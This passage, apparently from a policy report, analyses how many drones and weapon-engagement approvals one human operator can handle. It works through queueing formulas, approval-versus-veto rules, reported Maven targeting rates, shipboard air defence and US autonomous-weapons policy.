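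Sector limits are also meant for trained people and, usually, short peaks. Welch describes his calculated capacity as what an experienced team could handle under favourable conditions during a brief burst of traffic. In the New York centre's sectors on one busy day, few peaks above 13 aircraft lasted more than two minutes. A limit of 15 aircraft is therefore poor evidence that one newly trained operator could supervise 15 drones through a whole shift, especially since a sector may have more than one controller.

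The FAA's current model draws on a full year of traffic data. A military unit that has just moved to a new area has no such record, and the enemy may change tactics before the unit can build one. Even a long record may not show how much controllers can handle. Welch notes that managers were already using the old limits when he collected his peak counts, so those limits partly determined the counts.

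Air traffic managers can also delay traffic. EUROCONTROL's *Performance Review Report 2024* puts delays related to air traffic management at 2.13 minutes per flight, which cost airspace users about €2.8 billion. A unit searching farmland can delay its work in the same way by holding drones on the ground, but a unit under attack cannot.

A unit that cannot delay its work has to keep more capacity in reserve. Suppose two operators each supervise four of the imaginary drones and one operator's control station fails. If the other operator takes over all eight, the queueing model predicts that he or she will be busy 93 percent of the time and that the average wait will be 52 seconds, up from 13 seconds before the failure. To stay busy less than 70 percent of the time after such a failure, each operator would have to start with only two drones.

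## Estimating how many weapon engagements one person can approve

If the vehicles are armed, someone may also have to approve each attack, and limiting the number of vehicles does not limit how many of these decisions come up. A drone can fly for hours without help and then find three possible targets in a minute.

Looking after 40 of the more capable drones in the earlier example takes about 33 percent of one operator's time. If each drone also reports two possible targets an hour, and the operator needs 30 seconds to judge each one, those 80 decisions an hour take up the other 67 percent. Doubling the drones' neglect time would lower the total only to about 83 percent, because the operator would still have as many targets to judge.

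An operator supervising four of the imaginary drones has less time for approvals. The drones take up 60 percent of the operator's time, so a 70 percent ceiling leaves six minutes an hour, enough for twelve 30-second decisions or three two-minute ones.

### What the approver has to check

Engagement approval is a person's decision to permit the use of a weapon against a particular target. Suppose a drone's software marks a truck beside a farmhouse as a rocket launcher. The approver first has to decide whether it really is a launcher, perhaps by comparing the picture with a second sensor or an earlier report. Next, the approver checks for civilians, including anyone who might reach the truck before the weapon does. The approver then checks whether the truck is a lawful target, whether a commander has put the area off limits, and whether they have the authority to permit this strike. Finally,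 the approver confirms that nothing has changed since the drone took the picture.

Software can do some of this checking. In the simulator that Cummings and Mitchell used, operators could arm a weapon only when the aircraft was directly over a target and within the permitted time. Such a check prevents a strike at the wrong place or time, but it does not show that the truck is a rocket launcher.

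The approver also needs to know when to doubt the software. The Maven Smart System is American software that helps soldiers find targets and send strike requests up the chain of command. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers using it noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. An approver who had not noticed the drop in performance might have kept trusting the software as much as before.

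The operator's last check may have to come some time before impact. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have software that takes control for the last 500 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in 18 seconds. An operator who cannot call off the attack during those seconds cannot respond if a child walks into view.

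### From decision time to decisions per hour

The largest number of decisions one person can make in an hour is:

Decisions per hour = B × 3,600 / D

B is the maximum fraction of time the person may be busy, and D is the average decision time in seconds. With a limit of 70 percent, a person who takes 30 seconds per decision can make 84 decisions an hour, one who takes 120 seconds can make 21, and one who takes ten minutes can make four.

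This bound counts decisions, including refusals. If the approver turns down half the requests, 84 decisions an hour produce 42 attacks. The bound assumes that the approver has no other work. The 70 percent limit is a rough guide that rests mainly on the Tomahawk experiment.

The analyst has to measure D under realistic conditions, including some requests that the approver should refuse. If every request in a trial is valid, people may learn to approve quickly, and the measured decision time will be too short for a mission in which some requests are wrong.

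### When requests have deadlines

A target may drive away, or a drone may run low on battery, before the approver answers. If requests arrive at random and decision times follow an exponential distribution, the average time from request to answer is:

Average time to answer = D / (1 − B)

Here B is the approver's actual busy time. The share of requests that take longer than t seconds is:

Share later than t = e^(−t × (1 − B)/D)

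The table applies both formulas to decisions that average 30 seconds.

| Requests per hour | Busy time | Average time to answer | Answers that take over 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 30% | 43 s | 25% |
| 60 | 50% | 60 s | 37% |
| 84 | 70% | 100 s | 55% |
| 108 | 90% | 300 s | 82% |

At 84 requests an hour, the approver is within the 70 percent limit, yet more than half the answers miss a one-minute deadline. To get at least three in four answers within a minute, the unit could send the approver only about 36 requests an hour. Even with no queue, about 14 percent of answers would be late because some decisions take more than a minute.

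Extending the deadline to five minutes would cut the share of late answers at 84 requests an hour to only 5 percent. But if decisions averaged 120 seconds, an approver who was busy 70 percent of the time would take an average of 400 seconds to answer, and 47 percent of the answers would miss that deadline.

These figures assume that late requests stay in the queue. If the software removed them, the operator would reach the remaining requests sooner, but the unit would still lose the opportunities that expired. If every decision took exactly 30 seconds, the average time to answer would be 65 seconds instead of 100 for an operator who is busy 70 percent of the time.

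### Fifty requests in five minutes

Targets can also appear in bursts, for example when a column of vehicles comes out of a forest. Suppose an approver receives 50 requests in five minutes. At 30 seconds each, the approver can handle ten in that time. Handling all 50 would leave six seconds for each, including the time to open and read the request.

If the approver kept to 30 seconds per request, the batch would take 25 minutes. The approver would answer the last request about 20 minutes after it arrived, and by then the vehicle in the picture could have moved.

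If no other requests came in that hour, the 50 decisions would keep the approver busy for only 42 percent of it. A planner therefore needs to know the largest burst the unit expects as well as the hourly total.

### Approval compared with a veto

An approval rule requires a person's consent before the weapon attacks, whereas a veto rule, also called management by exception, lets it attack after a set time unless a person refuses. The difference matters most when there are more requests than the person can review.

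In the burst of 50, suppose five of the requests are mistaken, one of them among the ten that the person reviews. Suppose also that a 30-second review catches every mistake. After the burst, the results would be:

| | Approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Requests reviewed | 10 | 10 |
| Valid targets attacked | 9 | 45 |
| Valid targets still waiting | 36 | 0 |
| Mistaken attacks | 0 | 4 |

When the operator is overloaded, an approval rule delays attacks or loses targets, while a veto rule lets unchecked attacks go ahead. But approval protects against mistakes only if the approver keeps taking the time to check. If the approver rushed through all 50 requests at six seconds each and caught only one of the five mistakes, the unit would attack 45 valid targets and make four mistaken attacks, the same as with a veto.

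The same thing happens over a longer period. If software proposes 120 attacks an hour and the person can review 84, the other 36 go ahead unreviewed under a veto system. At 1,000 proposals an hour, 916 go ahead unreviewed.

The length of the veto period matters too. In the four-aircraft experiment, operators had up to 30 seconds to stop an attack. If a review takes 30 seconds on average and review times are exponentially distributed, an operator who starts at once will still finish too late 37 percent of the time. A veto system could reduce this risk by letting the operator pause the countdown while looking at the target.

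Which rule does less harm depends on how likely an unreviewed request is to be valid and how harmful a mistaken attack is compared with a missed target. If nine requests in ten are valid, letting them proceed does less harm than blocking them only if a mistaken attack is less than nine times as harmful as a missed target. That may be true for a missile approaching a ship, but it is much less likely for a truck in a village. The law of war also forbids attacks on civilians, whatever a commander expects to gain.

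A drone's technical abilities do not show how many decisions its operator has to make, because the same drone can operate under either rule. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) discusses the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can find, track and attack targets by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still had to decide whether to attack each target the drone found.

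### Approving a group of targets

An approver can save time by treating several targets as a group, because some checks apply to all of them. Suppose five tanks are crossing an empty field. The first takes 30 seconds to approve, and each of the others adds 10 seconds because the approver has already looked for civilians and checked the rules. The group takes 70 seconds, so one person who is busy 70 percent of the time could approve 36 such groups an hour, or 180 tanks. If each tank stood beside a different house, every one might need the full 30 seconds, and the same person could approve only 84 tanks an hour.

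American policy allows this kind of approval. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The directive's examples, as quoted by Just Security, include a particular formation of enemy tanks.

A group of targets can scatter before the weapons arrive. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm sent to attack a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have dispersed to find cover. A tank moving at 20 kilometres an hour could have travelled almost 7 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the swarm might have to search about 140 square kilometres. It could find other vehicles there that the approver never saw. According to the article, the directive does not make clear whether the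 swarm may hunt for the individual tanks, or how far the commander would be responsible if it attacked unlawfully.

If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its operator intended, the directive requires it to end the attack or get further input from the operator. One group approval could therefore turn into many separate requests. If ten tanks scattered and the swarm requested input on each one, the approver would suddenly have five minutes of work.

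### Adding approvers

Sharing a queue helps approvers much as it helps operators who share a fleet. If two people each handle 84 requests an hour from separate queues, an answer takes 100 seconds on average, and 55 percent of answers take over a minute. If they share one queue of all 168 requests, the average falls to 59 seconds, and 37 percent take over a minute.

Five people working without pause at 30 seconds per decision could clear the burst of 50 in about five minutes. If each could be busy only 70 percent of the time, the unit would need eight. They would have to be on duty when the burst arrived, even if they had little to do for the rest of the hour. They would also need to see one another's decisions, or two of them might each send a weapon at the same truck.

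Extra staff help only if they work on the slowest step. Suppose an analyst spends 30 seconds identifying each target and a legal adviser then spends 120 seconds on it. With one adviser, the team can handle 21 requests an hour no matter how many analysts it has. Having two people review every target may catch more errors, but it doubles the work for each request.

### Reported targeting rates

The best-known goal is for firing units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting the targets they dismiss as well as those they choose. Army leaders hoped units could reach it using the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps' version of Maven, according to Probasco, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who studied how the corps developed the system through a series of exercises.

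This was an aim for the firing units together. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes the CSET report as describing a goal of helping "a commander" process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, which sounds more like a rate for one person. One person would have 3.6 seconds per decision when working without pauses, or 2.5 seconds when busy 70 percent of the time. If the rate is instead shared across the units, they would need 12 approvers in total for 30-second decisions and 48 for two-minute decisions, with each approver busy 70 percent of the time.

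Probasco also found that the corps had matched the performance of the American time-critical targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. This comparison does not show how long anyone spent on the final decision. Maven highlights images for analysts and passes requests between analysts, decision-makers and firing units, so it can save a great deal of work without shortening the approver's review. If all 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally and were busy 70 percent of the time, each could spend 50 seconds on a decision. In practice, many of them would be doing other jobs.

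The Washington research institute CSIS reports in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times as many as was possible before the system existed. Spread evenly over the day, this is about 42 strikes an hour, which two approvers could handle if each decision took two minutes and each approver were busy 70 percent of the time.

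The total is therefore compatible with careful review, but does not show that it took place. Strikes at the start of a war may come in waves, when approvers could have had far less than two minutes. But staff may have chosen and checked many of the targets before the war began. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI tools could turn processes that had taken hours or days into seconds (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). In that statement, he did not specify how long the final human decision takes.

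The Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Mother Jones. A total of 300,000 would average about 15 an hour. The total counts detections, some of which an army may reject, strike much later, or never act on. Neither figure measures how long an officer looked at each target.

To judge any of these claims, an investigator would need records of when each request reached the approver and when the approver opened and answered it. The records would also have to show how many requests people refused and what earlier reviewers had checked. An investigator could not work this out from the average number of strikes per hour.

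### Shipboard air defence

Defending a ship against missiles leaves the least time for decisions. Suppose five missiles appear together, 100 seconds away. An officer who takes 30 seconds to approve each interception can approve only three before the missiles arrive, and fewer if the interceptors need time to reach them. With one or two missiles, the same officer would have time to approve every interception.

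Navy exercises may not show where operators' performance starts to fall. *Modeling of Cognitive Loading aboard Naval Surface Combatants* (Iversen and DiVita, 2019) reports that American fleet exercises usually present one or two threats at a time instead of salvos of five or six, and that the simulated threats fly and behave differently from real ones. The exercises may provide one or two useful data points a year, but the researchers wanted tens or hundreds to locate the decline.

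On an American warship, the tactical action officer is in charge of fighting the ship. Iversen and DiVita say this officer monitors a combat-system terminal, an audio handset, a chat program, several web-based data sessions and a radio channel, none connected to the others. If each took five seconds to check, the officer would spend 25 seconds gathering information before starting to decide. The officer also reports to superiors and answers questions from the crew.

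Iversen and DiVita described a model of the whole air defence team. Each simulated crew member observes events, interprets them, decides, acts and spends time talking to others. Running the model with increasingly large salvos can show where work piles up. They had not yet used it to evaluate crews, so it does not provide a decision time for the throughput formula. They also warned that the Navy had relied on experts' rough guesses about how long and difficult each task was. If an expert guesses 15 seconds and the true time is 30, the calculated limit will be twice as high as it should be.

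### What American policy requires

Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its policy rules set no maximum number of approvals per hour and no minimum decision time. According to Just Security, the phrase has no formal definition, and the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that this was deliberate because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

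Other requirements affect the approver's workload indirectly. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand and must clearly show which actions are theirs and which are the system's. The department must also test weapons in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. A test with a realistic burst of approval requests would fit these requirements, but the directive does not require one.

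The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before use in the field. An operator-supervised weapon is exempt from this review if it defends a crewed ship or an occupied base against attacks that are too fast or numerous to handle otherwise, and if it attacks only equipment such as missiles. The requirement for appropriate human judgment still applies to exempt weapons.

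The US directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human "in the loop", although people often describe American policy that way. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed this out before the 2023 revision, which did not add such a requirement.

The policy may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. No new text appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 version is the latest available.

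A separate Pentagon doctrine on targeting, revised and approved in April 2026, points towards more use of the veto. The doctrine is unpublished, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried the report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the doctrine, people now initiate actions, but in future AI may initiate them while people monitor. It adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems, and that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing present practice, so the response need not contradict the doctrine's account of a possible future.

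Some members of Congress want firmer limits. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a hurried update could put American and allied forces at risk, and asked what the department would do if the revision shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgment. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep authority over lethal force with people. A general requirement of human authority would not by itself limit how fast one person approves targets, because an officer who approves 1,000 an hour still has formal authority over each one.

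International rules are no closer to setting a rate. More than 120 countries held talks in Geneva in November 2026 and agreed to spend two more years on proposals that may or may not be binding. Mother Jones reports that nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for binding rules within a year and a ban on using autonomous weapons against people. Human Rights Watch (2023) has called for a treaty, and for the Pentagon to make its weapon reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers.

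### The dispute over fast approval

Opponents of fast approval argue that a person with only a few seconds per target is approving attacks in name only. The approver cannot study the picture, look for civilians and check for changes in that time, so must rely on the software's recommendation. In Dunlap's tests with combat aircraft, operators grew used to accepting the software's proposals, which gives this argument some support.

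Supporters of fast approval reply that much of the checking happens earlier. In Probasco's account, soldiers identify and locate possible targets, filter out those that are not lawful and valid, and rank the rest before assigning any to a firing unit. If a team has spent an hour studying a bunker, the final approver may need only 20 seconds to confirm that nobody has moved in next door, so calling this a 20-second decision would be misleading.

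This reply works best for targets that don't move. Information about a truck may be out of date within minutes, and the approver then has to repeat some of the checks. Earlier screening also helps less if everyone relies on the same data. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are mistaken. If analysts catch 90 percent of these and the approver catches half of the rest, two or three get through. But if the analysts and the approver all trust the same wrong label from the software, the approver may catch none of the mistakes the analysts missed.

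Commanders can also delegate authority over an area. For instance, a commander might confirm that civilians have left a valley and then permit attacks on any armoured vehicle there until noon. One careful decision could then replace dozens of rushed ones, but the permission is safe only while the valley stays free of civilians, so someone has to keep watching and be able to withdraw it. Such a permission may also change the weapon's legal category. Just Security suggests that "any armored vehicle" may be too broad to count as a specific target group under Directive 3000.09. A weapon that chose its own targets within that class would then be autonomous and would normally need senior review.

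The case for delegation is much stronger in missile defence. The crew may have less than two minutes, a delay can lead to the loss of the ship, and the target is a missile rather than a person, although the crew must still make sure that it is not a civilian or friendly aircraft. These reasons do not justify the same speed for an attack on a parked truck that will still be there in ten minutes. Commanders should therefore shorten a review only as much as they need to in order to act before the target escapes or does harm.

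The two sides also disagree about how well people can check a target in a few seconds, which a unit could test before deployment. In an exercise, the organisers could mix invalid targets into the requests without telling the approvers which they were, then repeat the trial at several speeds. The invalid targets are needed because an approver who accepts 99 percent of requests may be seeing well-screened targets or may have stopped checking.

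If an approver correctly refused all 60 planted targets in such a test, the unit could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of missed errors was below 5 percent. At 84 requests an hour, with one in ten planted, the test would take just over seven hours. The unit could then base its limit on the shortest decision time at which people still caught the errors. If that time were 45 seconds, one person could make at most 56 decisions an hour, and fewer if the requests had short deadlines or the approver was also supervising the drones.
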